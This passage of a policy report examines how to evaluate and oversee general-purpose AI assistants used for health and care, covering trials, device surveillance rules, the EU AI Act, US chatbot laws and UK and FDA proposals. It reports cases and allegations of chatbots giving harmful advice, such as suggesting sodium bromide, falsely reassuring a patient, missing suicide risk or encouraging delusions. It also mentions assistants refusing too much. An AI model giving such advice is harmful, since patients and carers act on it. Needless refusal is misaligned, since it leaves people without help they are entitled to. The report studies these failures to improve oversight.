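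People who used ChatGPT more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the study, and to spend less time with others. The researchers did not randomly assign how much people used it, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have talked to it more. Everyone in the study used ChatGPT, so the results also can't show whether they would have been less lonely without it. The model tested, GPT-4o, is obsolete.

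Therabot's trial had a comparison group without a chatbot but tested a specialised product. The ChatGPT study tested a general-purpose assistant and measured the right outcome for the carer's use, but had no such group. To assess that use, an assessor would need a trial that compared a general-purpose assistant with no chatbot on the same outcome, ideally with a carers' group or a telephone befriending service as a further comparison.

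### From scenarios to patients

People with real symptoms may describe them better than someone who has only read about them, because they can feel where the pain is and notice when it changes. But they may also be frightened, confused or embarrassed. The Oxford results may therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic about people who are actually ill.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested a Google chatbot that took medical histories from 98 patients in a primary care clinic. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one on the safety grounds they had set in advance, although they corrected or added to as many as six. The study was limited to one hospital and had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid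 for it.

The study recorded no safety stops in 98 conversations, which is a good start, but the sample is small. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The study resembles the pilot that NICE describes under standard 15, on real-world evidence, and the physicians provided the oversight that standard 6 requires. A carer using an assistant on her phone at home has neither a pilot nor physician oversight, so the result applies better to a clinic that wants to buy a similar product than to her.

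Purpose-built triage tools have more evidence from ordinary services. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review from October 2026, found that the tools recommended too little care in 2% to 17.2% of assessments and too much in 8% to 29%. None of the studies reported a serious adverse event caused by the AI. In one study, 53% of the people the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have recovered or gone elsewhere, but a test of the tool's accuracy would have counted its advice as a success without measuring whether people followed it.

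Few studies of general-purpose assistants have measured outcomes so far. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a scoping review, covers 138 studies or reports of use by patients and the public. The largest group was about health information, and most studies in it rated the chatbot's answers or asked people for their opinions. When researchers tested whether a chatbot could simplify medical texts, they usually measured how readable the result was or how well people understood it soon afterwards, not whether anyone's health improved.

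Social care has even less evidence, since no published trial seems to have tested a general-purpose assistant there. Yet some uses in social care would be easier to study than triage. Researchers could randomly assign carers to write to the council with an assistant or with a charity's template, then compare what the council learns about the needs of the person being cared for and how much support it offers. They wouldn't have to wait for a rare emergency to see a difference, and they could count the assistant's mistakes in the letters.

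## Incident reports and post-market surveillance

A test with 60 vignettes or a trial with 1,298 people will almost certainly miss an error that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. Medical device regulators face the same problem, so they make manufacturers keep collecting safety data after a product goes on sale. In Britain, the makers of general-purpose assistants have no such duty. Most of the evidence of harm from assistants therefore comes from case reports, an expert ranking of hazards, companies' own statistics and lawsuits. Together, these are strong evidence that assistants sometimes contribute to serious harm, but they don't show how often.

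### How surveillance works for a device

Suppose the carer's AI assistant were a medical device. Her father is confused and his glucose is low, and the assistant tells her he is probably tired and should sleep. She gives him orange juice anyway, he recovers, and she complains to the manufacturer the next day.

The manufacturer must already have a written plan for gathering and analysing complaints like hers. It also has to monitor public safety information about similar products from competitors and seek feedback from users. The MHRA considers this feedback particularly important for devices that people use with little or no professional help.

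The manufacturer then decides whether the event was a serious incident. The MHRA's *Vigilance reporting requirements* defines a serious incident as one in which something went wrong, the manufacturer suspects that its device contributed, and the problem led or might have led to death or a serious deterioration in someone's health. The father's recovery makes no difference, because the MHRA includes cases in which first aid or other self-help prevented the harm. It also includes indirect harm, such as a missed diagnosis or late treatment, which is important for software because software rarely injures anyone directly. The MHRA's *Identifying adverse incidents for Software as a Medical Device* describes indirect harm as the most probable outcome of an incident.

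Even if the carer had forgotten to mention gliclazide, the manufacturer would have to report the incident if poor design or unclear instructions had contributed to her mistake.

Manufacturers must report most serious incidents within 15 days. The deadline is 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration, and two days for a serious threat to public health. The manufacturer investigates and tells the MHRA whether it will take corrective action, such as a recall. If the manufacturer thinks the incident was not serious and the MHRA disagrees, the MHRA's view prevails.

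Manufacturers do not have to report less serious incidents individually, but they must record them and look for trends. They set thresholds in advance, based on the number of incidents they expect, and report a significant increase in number or severity if it could change the balance of risks and benefits. Trend analysis therefore requires an estimate of the normal rate, which nobody outside the companies has for AI assistants.

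Patients and professionals can also report problems directly. The MHRA's Yellow Card scheme accepts reports from anyone about medicines and medical devices, including software, apps and AI. It has a separate form for software with a medical purpose, according to the MHRA's *Electronic Prescribing and Medicines Administration Systems*. In the United States, the FDA publishes reports from manufacturers, hospitals and the public in a database called MAUDE. The FDA warns against using it to calculate how often a device fails, because many incidents go unreported and the database does not record how many people use each device.

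### Few reports do not mean few errors

The MHRA had received few reports about AI devices when it held a workshop on surveillance in March 2025. According to its *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* (2025), participants suggested that the devices might be working well, that people might not know what to report or how, or that effective monitoring might be too difficult. Participants also heard anecdotes of errors in the NHS, and some thought that manufacturers feared a report would look like an admission of guilt. The MHRA has since tried to get more reports by asking GP practices to report AI inaccuracies, including errors in transcripts and summaries of appointments (Pulse, *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme*).

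Researchers also underreport harm, even in trials, where they have a defined group of participants to follow. The MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025) cites a review that found only 26% of trials of digital mental health products reported adverse events in their main results. When a trial does not mention harm, the researchers may have found none or may not have looked.

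Automated monitoring could find some problems without waiting for a complaint. Workshop participants examined FAMOS, a dashboard that two NHS hospitals were trying out. It tracks an AI product's outputs over time, the quality of the data it receives and how often professionals agree with it. One suggestion was to investigate any change of 5% from an agreed standard, and another was to set a low threshold for closer monitoring and a higher one for intervention. But the dashboard can't determine whether an error has occurred, so someone has to follow up each alert.

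FAMOS would be much less useful for the carer's assistant, because no professional is there to agree or disagree with the answer. Participants thought chatbots without an expert involved needed monitoring that could predict harm in time to prevent it. Nobody has shown that such monitoring works for general-purpose assistants.

### Duties that apply to assistants

The carer could try to submit a Yellow Card about her assistant, but the assistant's maker would not have to investigate, because the surveillance duties that the MHRA enforces do not cover products outside device law. Proposals to reform the scheme may eventually change this.

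The EU and some US states have rules that apply, or may apply, to assistants. The table compares them with the British rules for devices.

| | British device rules | EU AI Act | California's SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Makers of medical devices | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Operators of companion chatbots |
| What they report | Serious incidents, adverse trends and corrective action | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | Number of crisis referrals, and procedures for suicidal thoughts |
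| When | Within 2, 10 or 15 days for serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets deadlines | Every year from July 2027 |
| Who receives the reports | MHRA | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Suicide Prevention |

The EU duty is in *Article 55* of the AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Systemic risk is risk from the most capable models that could affect public health, safety or society on a large scale. The models behind the best-known assistants probably count as models with systemic risk. Serious incidents include those that directly or indirectly lead to a death or serious harm to someone's health, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

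A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply. Under the code's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a company reports a death within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, and serious physical or mental harm within 15. The company should look for incidents in police and media reports, social media and research, and tell users how to report them. Its final report should analyse the cause, including what the user typed and what the model answered, and any related pattern of near misses. These steps are quite close to what the MHRA asks of a device manufacturer. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which may reassure companies worried about incriminating themselves.

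The EU duty still has large gaps. A company can report only what it finds out, and a family may never connect a late diagnosis with a conversation with an AI assistant weeks earlier. Officials must also keep companies' reports confidential, so an assessor at NICE could not expect to see them. The Commission's more detailed draft guidance on serious incidents covers only the separate rules for high-risk AI systems, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*.

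In 2026, the European Union made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most assistants whose maker also developed the underlying model. The Office can inspect premises, order a company to explain its system or keep data, and impose fines. But the incident-reporting duty in the same amendment covers only high-risk systems, which probably don't include ordinary assistants that are not medical devices. The main duties for high-risk systems have also been delayed to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

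The US state laws mostly concern suicide and self-harm. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Washington and Oregon require operators to publish their procedures on their websites, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with such laws by mid-2026, although it names only eleven.

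It is less clear which of these laws apply to a general-purpose assistant. California's definition of a companion chatbot may be broad enough to include one, since a California State Assembly analysis of a later bill reports that a trade association has objected to the definition as too broad.

California will publish data from the annual reports, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243*, but the number of crisis referrals will be hard to interpret. It could rise because more users are in distress, because the software has become better at recognising them, or because it now shows a helpline to people who don't need one. The count also excludes failures to refer. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' test of ChatGPT Health, a count of crisis banners would have missed the ten vignettes about suicidal thoughts in which no banner appeared. The report would also omit the father's low glucose.

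### Case reports

Doctors have published a few detailed accounts of patients who came to harm after following a chatbot's advice. Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk describe the best-known one in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A 60-year-old man wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide, which is toxic in large amounts, and used it for three months. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and later had hallucinations.

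The doctors diagnosed bromide poisoning but could only infer, though reasonably, that ChatGPT played a part, because they never saw the man's conversation with it. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide without a specific health warning. But the man may have asked about cleaning products, or ignored a warning that the doctors did not get.

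*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient who relied on ChatGPT's wrong explanation of his symptoms and got treatment late. A transient ischaemic attack is a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply that can precede a stroke.

Case reports show how harm can happen, but not how common it is. Doctors publish unusual cases, and bromide poisoning is so rare that someone was bound to ask where the bromide came from. If a man with pneumonia comes to hospital two days late, the doctor may never ask whether an assistant told him to wait. The most common kind of harm may therefore be the least likely to appear in a journal. Case reports also leave out benefits, such as when a chatbot sends someone to hospital in time.

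### ECRI's ranking

ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first among the health technology hazards of 2026 in *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*. ECRI chooses the hazards it considers most urgent, which are not necessarily those that cause the most frequent or severe incidents, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*. The ranking therefore does not show that chatbots hurt more patients than any other technology.

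ECRI draws on incident investigations, reporting databases and its own tests. In one test, it asked a chatbot whether staff could place the return electrode for electrosurgery over a patient's shoulder blade. The chatbot wrongly approved the position, which could cause burns. This is a clear error, but it occurred in a test, and the question is one for operating theatre staff rather than a carer. ECRI also did not test ChatGPT Health or other chatbots designed for health. The ranking is best read as expert judgement that the problem needs attention now.

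The fourth hazard on the list is that recall notices for home diabetes devices do not always reach the people who use them. AI assistants have an advantage here because the company behind one can correct its model for everyone at once instead of tracing each faulty product. But the company can also make that correction without telling anyone what was wrong.

### Distress in companies' own data

Only AI companies can count both worrying conversations and the total number of conversations. OpenAI published its most detailed figures in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In a given week, about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is about 1.2 million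 people.

These figures measure distress among users, not harm caused by ChatGPT. Suicidal thoughts are fairly common, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who experience them. Some may have felt better after the conversation and others worse, but OpenAI did not follow up with them. OpenAI also warned that because such conversations are rare, small changes in method can alter the numbers considerably.

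OpenAI also asked clinicians to judge the model's answers. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether an answer was desirable. This much disagreement would be a problem for any surveillance scheme, because the number of serious errors counted would depend on who reviewed the answers.

In *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025), Anthropic found that 2.9% of conversations with its assistant were emotional, and that users' language tended to become slightly more positive as these conversations went on. This is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic acknowledged that it could not show lasting effects, and a person who sounds more cheerful at the end of a conversation may be no better the next day.

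According to the MHRA, the manufacturer of a therapy chatbot may have to report, for example, responses that enable suicidal thoughts or delusions, but only if the chatbot is a medical device.

### What the lawsuits can establish

Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. More than a dozen private suits also allege harm. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

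These are allegations, not findings, however many suits are filed. Lawyers choose cases with severe harm and good records, so the cases can't show how often harm occurs. A state may also be able to show that a company misled the public about safety without proving that a particular answer caused a particular death.

The suits could still produce better evidence about cause than case reports do. A court can order a company to hand over complete conversations, internal tests and staff messages, none of which the doctors in the bromide case had. If a case goes to trial, experts on both sides can examine what the model wrote and what else was happening in the person's life. The public may see very little of this if the parties settle.

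### How large a sample would reviewers need?

Even a very low error rate could affect many people. Microsoft's consumer products together receive about 50 million health questions a day. If an assistant answered that many with one serious error per 100,000 answers, it would make 500 serious errors a day, or more than 180,000 a year. Many of these errors would do no harm, because the user would ignore the advice or ask someone else.

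To check whether the rate was that low, reviewers could read a random sample of conversations, treating each as one question. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If this chance is 5% or less, reviewers who find no errors can rule out a rate above *p* with 95% confidence. For a rate of one in 100,000, this requires about 299,600 conversations. The usual shortcut, dividing three by the rate, gives 300,000. If the reviewers found one error, they would need about 474,000 conversations to support the same conclusion.

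At five minutes each, 300,000 conversations would take 25,000 hours to review, or about 14 full-time reviewers working for a year. If the reviewers recognised only half of the serious errors, they would need twice as many conversations. The conversations must also be independent, so ten with one anxious person about the same rash should not count as ten separate observations. An AI judge would be cheaper, but the AI judges in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* were too lenient to replace human reviewers.

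A model update could make the sample obsolete before the reviewers had finished. If the company replaced its model every two months, it would need about 86 reviewers to finish in time, and they would then have to start again. Research offers little help with this problem so far. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on testing AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Only 14 focused mainly on whether evidence remains valid over time.

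Reviewers can save a lot of work by concentrating on dangerous topics. Suppose 5% of the questions concern urgent symptoms or medicines, and all 500 daily errors occur among them. The error rate within this group would be one in 5,000, so reviewers would need only about 15,000 conversations, which would take 1,250 hours. However, the software that selects the conversations would have to recognise these topics. A carer who writes that her father seems tired and won't eat his dinner may be describing an emergency without using the obvious words. Reviewers would still need a random sample of the other conversations, if only to find out what the software missed.

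They could also keep the questions from an old sample, put them to each new model, and read only the answers that had changed in an important way. This would work well for single questions but less well for long conversations, because the user might have replied differently to a different answer.

### What a workable scheme needs

For informal use, a scheme would have to go further than the monitoring plan in the ESF's standard 16. Companies would need to use shared definitions to publish how many health conversations they handle, by broad topic and country. Without these counts, 50 reports about one assistant and five about another could mean only that the first has ten times as many users.

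The record of each answer should also include the model version, the company's instructions to the model, and whether the assistant used web search or its memory of earlier conversations. The MHRA asks device manufacturers for a unique identifier where one exists, so that investigators know which product was involved. If a report names only "ChatGPT" and OpenAI has since changed the model, investigators may not be able to tell which version gave the answer.

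Linking conversations to health outcomes would be the most valuable part of surveillance and the hardest to build. An assistant could ask users a few days later whether they sought care and what happened, but people who are very ill are unlikely to answer. It would be better to recruit volunteers who let researchers link their conversations to their NHS records. Researchers could then look for late diagnoses after reassuring advice and compare their rate with that among similar people who searched the web or asked nobody.

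Clinicians and carers need a simple way to report problems. An A&E doctor could ask a patient who arrived late whether an assistant had influenced the decision to wait, as doctors already ask about medicines. Care workers should be able to report as well, since they may notice an invented allergy in a care plan. The reporting form must allow for cases where the injured person was not the user, like the father in the example.

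A report button inside the assistant would reach more people but could produce too many reports to read. If one in 10,000 of the 50 million daily questions led to a report, there would be 5,000 reports a day. Participants at the MHRA's surveillance workshop had similar worries about AI devices. The MHRA can already let device manufacturers report similar incidents with a known cause together in a spreadsheet, with a trend analysis. A scheme for assistants could do the same, and individually investigate only deaths, serious injuries and new kinds of error.

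Finally, someone outside the company must be able to act on the results. Neither NICE nor the MHRA has much power over an assistant that is not a medical device and that no health service is buying. The EU's AI Office comes closest to having the right powers, since it can demand information, inspect a company and order changes needed to comply with the AI Act. A British body would need at least the power to see records, require corrections and publish its findings. If reporting remained voluntary, the most careful company would probably report the most incidents and so look the most dangerous.

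### Monitoring and confidentiality

People tell assistants things they might not tell a doctor, and some would stop if they thought a stranger might read them. This could do harm, for example if a lonely carer no longer felt able to say she was thinking about suicide. But someone has to read some of the conversations to check whether the assistant responded safely.

The objection applies most strongly to monitoring people in real time. A proposed California law would stop a companion chatbot from replying after a credible expression of crisis until a human moderator had reviewed the message. The moderator might notice a danger that the software had misjudged, but a person in crisis would be left without an answer while a stranger read their message. The chatbot could at least show a helpline first.

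A surveillance scheme can estimate an error rate without identifying anyone. California's annual reports, for instance, must not contain user identifiers or personal information, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025). In Anthropic's study, a model summarised conversations and sorted them into groups, and staff saw only groups that contained enough people. Microsoft took a similar approach in its study of Copilot.

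Such methods count topics well but are poor at finding medical errors. A summary might record that a carer asked about a man's low blood sugar and received advice, but leave out that the advice was to let him sleep. For the riskiest topics, clinicians would have to read the conversations themselves. They could do so in a secure system with names removed, under the same duty of confidentiality that they owe their patients. Removing names would not guarantee anonymity, because a message that mentions a 79-year-old man's illnesses, village and daughter's job could identify him to a neighbour.

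Asking users for permission would be fairer, but people with the most private conversations may refuse, which would bias the sample. A reasonable compromise would be to review a small random sample unless users opt out, and to require explicit consent before linking anyone's conversations to medical records. The company would have to explain this clearly when people start using the assistant, not only in its terms of service.

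Incident reports raise fewer difficulties, because the person who reports a problem can choose to attach the conversation. But most of what the carer typed is about her father, who may be too confused to agree to share it. When a member of the public reports a problem with a device, the MHRA asks the manufacturer to check whether that person is willing to share their details. If they are not, the manufacturer can leave those fields blank. A scheme for assistants could extend this option to the person being cared for, and give investigators only the part of the conversation they need.

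## Official and expert proposals for adapting the tiers

British and American officials published proposals for healthcare AI in the late summer of 2026, and academics have suggested others. Most would improve the regulation of products that already have a medical purpose and a maker who accepts responsibility for it. The most useful idea for an assistant with no single task comes from the FDA, which suggests in a discussion paper that AI products be tested roughly as doctors are, by sampling their competence. But the FDA could require such a test only for medical devices, so the maker of an ordinary assistant could still decline it.

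### What the National Commission heard

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise it on new rules. The chair, Alastair Denniston, is a hospital eye specialist, and his deputy, Henrietta Hughes, is a GP and England's Patient Safety Commissioner. The commission's call for evidence ran from 19 December 2025 to 2 February 2026 and drew 761 responses, about two thirds from individuals, according to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026).

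According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, 73% of respondents, and 81% of patients and the public, disagreed that the current rules were sufficient for safety and performance. Respondents agreed much less about what was wrong. While 77% of patients and the public thought the rules were somewhat or too loose, 65% of industry respondents thought them somewhat or too restrictive. Among healthcare providers, 48% called the rules restrictive and 38% called them loose.

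The respondents chose to take part, so these percentages do not represent the country. They are also weak evidence about general-purpose assistants, because most of the questions concerned AI that health services and professionals use. The MHRA invited views on monitoring AI systems that people use beyond their original purpose, but its summary of the answers does not cover this. Its list of organisations that responded includes Microsoft, the Care Association Alliance and Dementia Carers Count, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, although organisations could ask not to be named.

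The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people (MHRA, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026). On 6 October the government accepted all of them and set out first steps for each (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI*, 2026). The MHRA still has to turn the recommendations into rules, since acceptance does not itself change the law.

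The official announcement of the recommendations concerns AI-enabled medical devices and AI in people's NHS care. Neither it nor HTN's longer summary mentions assistants that the public uses independently. Bone (2026), in *Government accepts all 44 recommendations from regulation of AI in healthcare report*, notes that the government described its acceptance as a commitment to a new approach to "AI device regulation". In the foreword to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), Denniston and Hughes write that the system should keep out technologies that are unsafe, ineffective or not yet ready. This assumes that somebody controls which technologies get in, but the carer with the diabetic father got her assistant from an app store.

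### The British plan and the carer's phone

The best-known recommendation is staged authorisation, which the MHRA compares to L-plates for learner drivers. A company would first deploy a new model under close supervision and tight restrictions, for instance with a healthcare provider that had shown it was ready to use AI. Evidence from this period would support a fuller authorisation, and monitoring would continue while the product was in use. The Commission also wants the MHRA to be able to approve planned changes in advance, because the current framework makes it hard to keep a model up to date.

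This could suit the home-care agency that buys an assistant for its staff, if the scheme accepted social care providers. The agency could start with explanations of medicines, have a manager check the answers for six months, and then add other tasks. But nobody checks the answers the daughter gets on her phone, and the company has already released the product to hundreds of millions of people. The company could run a supervised stage in a diabetes clinic and use the results to support wider use. However, carers at the clinic could ask a nurse, so a good result there would be weak evidence of how well the assistant would work on an evening when the father is confused and the clinic is closed.

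The Commission's recommendation to update the definition of a medical device could matter more. According to HTN, the aim is to clarify when device regulation covers software and AI products. If the test remained the maker's stated purpose, the new definition would probably confirm that the carer's assistant is not a medical device, but ChatGPT Health would probably count as one if the definition also covered functions built for health.

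The definition also affects another recommendation. The Commission found that many AI products are self-declared Class I devices, so regulators have a limited understanding of their risks and benefits, and that some may need more scrutiny before deployment. More scrutiny is reasonable, but it would make it more expensive for companies to admit to a medical purpose. Unless the new definition also covered competitors that make no medical claims, the displacement problem would get worse, and companies such as Numan could lose more users to general-purpose assistants.

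The Commission also proposes sharing responsibility among manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators. Contracts between a manufacturer and a provider would specify which risks each controls, so that frontline staff do not carry most of the responsibility after deployment. Providers would get an AI readiness toolkit and a collection of examples from other organisations. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), a commentary from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, explains the reasoning, which is that institutions need to ask whether a system is being used safely "here, by these people, for this purpose".

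The carer at home has no institution to ask this for her. Her only contract is the company's terms of service, which she did not negotiate and probably has not read. The Commission also wants patients to have redress if their care falls below a reasonable standard, but it is doubtful whether an assistant's answer counts as care. One industry respondent to the call for evidence suggested dividing responsibility according to what each party controls. Most of it would then fall on the assistant's maker, which controls the model, its instructions and the timing of updates, while the carer controls only what she asks and what she does with the answer.

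The Commission's recommendation to reform the Yellow Card scheme would be the easiest to extend to assistants. Some health professionals who responded to the call for evidence did not know that the scheme already covers AI devices, and respondents asked for guidance on what to report. The Commission recommends improving the scheme, making it easier for manufacturers to report declining performance, and letting the public search for safety information about specific devices. The MHRA could add a category for non-device products without waiting for a new definition. It would then have a record of complaints about assistants, but no power to make a company investigate them. The stronger penalties the Commission proposes are for manufacturers that break legal requirements, and device requirements do not apply to non-device products.

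### The FDA's two axes

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions, and asked for comments by 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change of policy, and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority for the ideas in it. These details are from *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared and therefore has an interest in the outcome.

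The FDA suggests judging each function of a product on two axes. One measures how independently the function acts, in four steps:

1. It gives non-directive information, such as a score for the risk of heart disease.
2. It gives information that directs action, such as telling someone to seek emergency care.
3. It takes action under a clinician's supervision.
4. It takes action autonomously.

The other axis measures how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Advice to use hydrocortisone cream for a poison ivy rash would rank low. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain would rank high, even though the software only provides information. Among autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would rank below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The FDA would expect more evidence for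 functions that rank higher on both axes.

The table below applies the two axes to the carer's five requests. The placements are an original analysis and not the FDA's.

| Request | Independence | Consequences of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to the council | Probably no medical function to place | Father may receive too little help |
| Explanation of gliclazide | Non-directive, but directs action if it covers whether he should take tonight's tablet | Moderate to severe |
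| Meal plan | Directs action | Moderate, or severe if he eats too little while taking gliclazide |
| Low reading with confusion | Directs action | Severe |
| Evening talks about loneliness | Mostly non-directive | Limited to severe, depending on how unwell she is |

The axes work better than NICE's groups for the low reading because the assessor would not have to choose between diagnosis, treatment and triage. All three would direct the carer to act, and a mistake in any of them could be severe. The loneliness request remains difficult because the consequences depend on her health.

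Assessors might also agree more often on the FDA's axis of consequences than on a tier. When Nwe and colleagues had specialists classify health apps, agreement was poor on the tier but good on whether an app's context made it riskier. Judging consequences on the FDA's axis is closer to the second task, but nobody seems to have tested whether people agree on the FDA's placements.

The FDA would also judge an answer by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it less directive. This is more sensible than the suggestion at the MHRA's workshop that "you may have this disease" is not medical advice. A function for patients could also rank higher than the same function for professionals, because patients often cannot check the output. The FDA would assess a conversation as a whole, since one that starts with general information can drift into instructions,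 as the carer's questions about gliclazide easily could.

The FDA repeats in the paper that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". In an earlier document on generative AI, it also limited its oversight to products that meet the definition of a device. An assessor would therefore have to decide whether an assistant is a device before using the two axes.

### Testing competence

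The ESF does not work for a whole assistant, mainly because its standards assume a defined purpose and population. The FDA suggests that a product whose users can ask almost anything could be evaluated the way doctors are. Examiners test a sample of doctors' knowledge and skills rather than every case they might meet, supervisors watch new doctors with patients, and checks continue throughout their careers. The FDA cites three academic proposals of this kind: an article by Patel and Blumenthal (2026), a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026), and a paper by Freyer and colleagues (2025).

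A product would first take a large set of tests outside clinical care. The FDA lists ten areas of competence, from which reviewers would choose according to the product's use and risk. Several match mistakes that could harm the carer's father:

- **Recognising danger:** whether the product notices an emergency as a conversation develops, and avoids both false reassurance and unnecessary alarm.
- **Staying within its limits:** whether a user can push it outside its purpose, and whether it refuses too much.
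- **Gathering information:** whether it asks follow-up questions and avoids settling on an explanation too early.
- **Calculating:** whether it adjusts doses for weight or kidney function and notices impossible values.
- **Communicating:** whether people with limited health literacy can understand it, and whether it encourages them to rely on it too much.

The other areas include admitting uncertainty, answering consistently when someone rephrases a question, and performing equally well for different groups of people. A further area applies to products that take actions themselves. The company would have to set the pass marks in advance, and the graders would have to be independent of both the company and the developer of the underlying model. Another AI model could do the grading if it were also independent of both. The company would test the finished product as people will use it, because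 the same model can score differently in two products.

Riskier products would then go through clinical confirmation. The company might test the product on past patients' questions, run it alongside real care without showing anyone the outputs, or have trained actors play patients. It might also ask clinicians to judge the product's answers in real cases, or carry out a prospective study, which the FDA would not always require. Where a question has no single correct answer, the paper suggests comparing the product with a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice".

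Comparing an assistant with the average clinician would be too strict for some uses and misleading for others. The man with the distressed mother has no clinician to ask at two in the morning, so an assistant somewhat worse than a doctor might still help him. But an assistant could match the average clinician when actors describe their symptoms clearly and still fail with a frightened carer who leaves out the kidney disease. The models in the Oxford trial similarly did better alone than with users. Actors would be a better test than written cases if some of them forgot facts and misunderstood answers as real users do.

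Sampling also seems riskier for language models than for doctors. An examiner can assume that a doctor who knows the guidelines can usually apply them to a patient, but the models that Zhao and colleagues tested often could not. The FDA acknowledges that the questions in public tests may appear in a model's training data and may not represent the patients who will use the product. An examining body would need a large stock of secret questions and have to replace them regularly.

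Besides having to pass examinations, doctors can lose the right to practise, and colleagues and patients can complain about them to a regulator. If the FDA's approach were applied to informal use of AI assistants, only the examination would carry over, unless some authority could act on a poor result.

The paper's most controversial question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. The company would repeat the original tests, have independent clinicians read a sample of real conversations, and look for changes in performance. Innolitics strongly supports the exchange, arguing that a trial tests only one version of a product in one population, that its cost can bankrupt a company before any sales, and that monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted.

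These are good arguments for products that change often, but patients would bear the extra risk while the data was collected. Monitoring would also miss some harm, because a grader who reads a conversation can identify a dangerous answer but not a reasonable-looking one that told someone to rest when they needed care. With the carer's assistant, the public has already accepted the uncertainty without getting any monitoring from outside the company in return.

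The FDA also asks about voluntary, confidential files in which a model's developer would describe the model's training data, known failures in healthcare, results for different groups and plans for updates. A device maker that builds on the model could refer to the file with the developer's permission. The files could be useful beyond devices, because the same developers often make general-purpose assistants. However, the FDA recognises that developers have little incentive to disclose this information, and the public could not read the files.

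### How a narrow purpose helped UpDoc

The FDA has already cleared one patient-facing product that uses a language model, UpDoc's diabetes software. It did so on 23 December 2025 through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. According to Innolitics, the language model handles the conversation with the patient, a fixed protocol determines the result, and a clinician supervises.

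This division makes the software much easier to assess. A reviewer can read the protocol line by line and check that the same inputs always produce the same result. The remaining risk lies mostly in the conversation, where the model might misinterpret a glucose reading or fail to pass on that the patient feels faint. A company can test for those mistakes because it knows which facts the protocol needs. The product also has a defined population and a clinician to contact, so most of the ESF's standards would apply without much difficulty.

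A general-purpose assistant usually has no protocol separate from the conversation, since the same model interprets the question and generates the recommendation. Its maker could build one for a few dangerous topics. For example, if someone mentioned low glucose and a glucose-lowering medicine, the assistant could switch to a fixed set of questions and instructions that experts had approved. An assessor could then examine that protocol as they would UpDoc's product, but the assistant would still have to recognise when to switch to it.

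UpDoc's clearance shows that device regulation can accommodate language models when a company accepts a narrow purpose, but it gives makers of general-purpose assistants no reason to accept one.

### Registers and published statements

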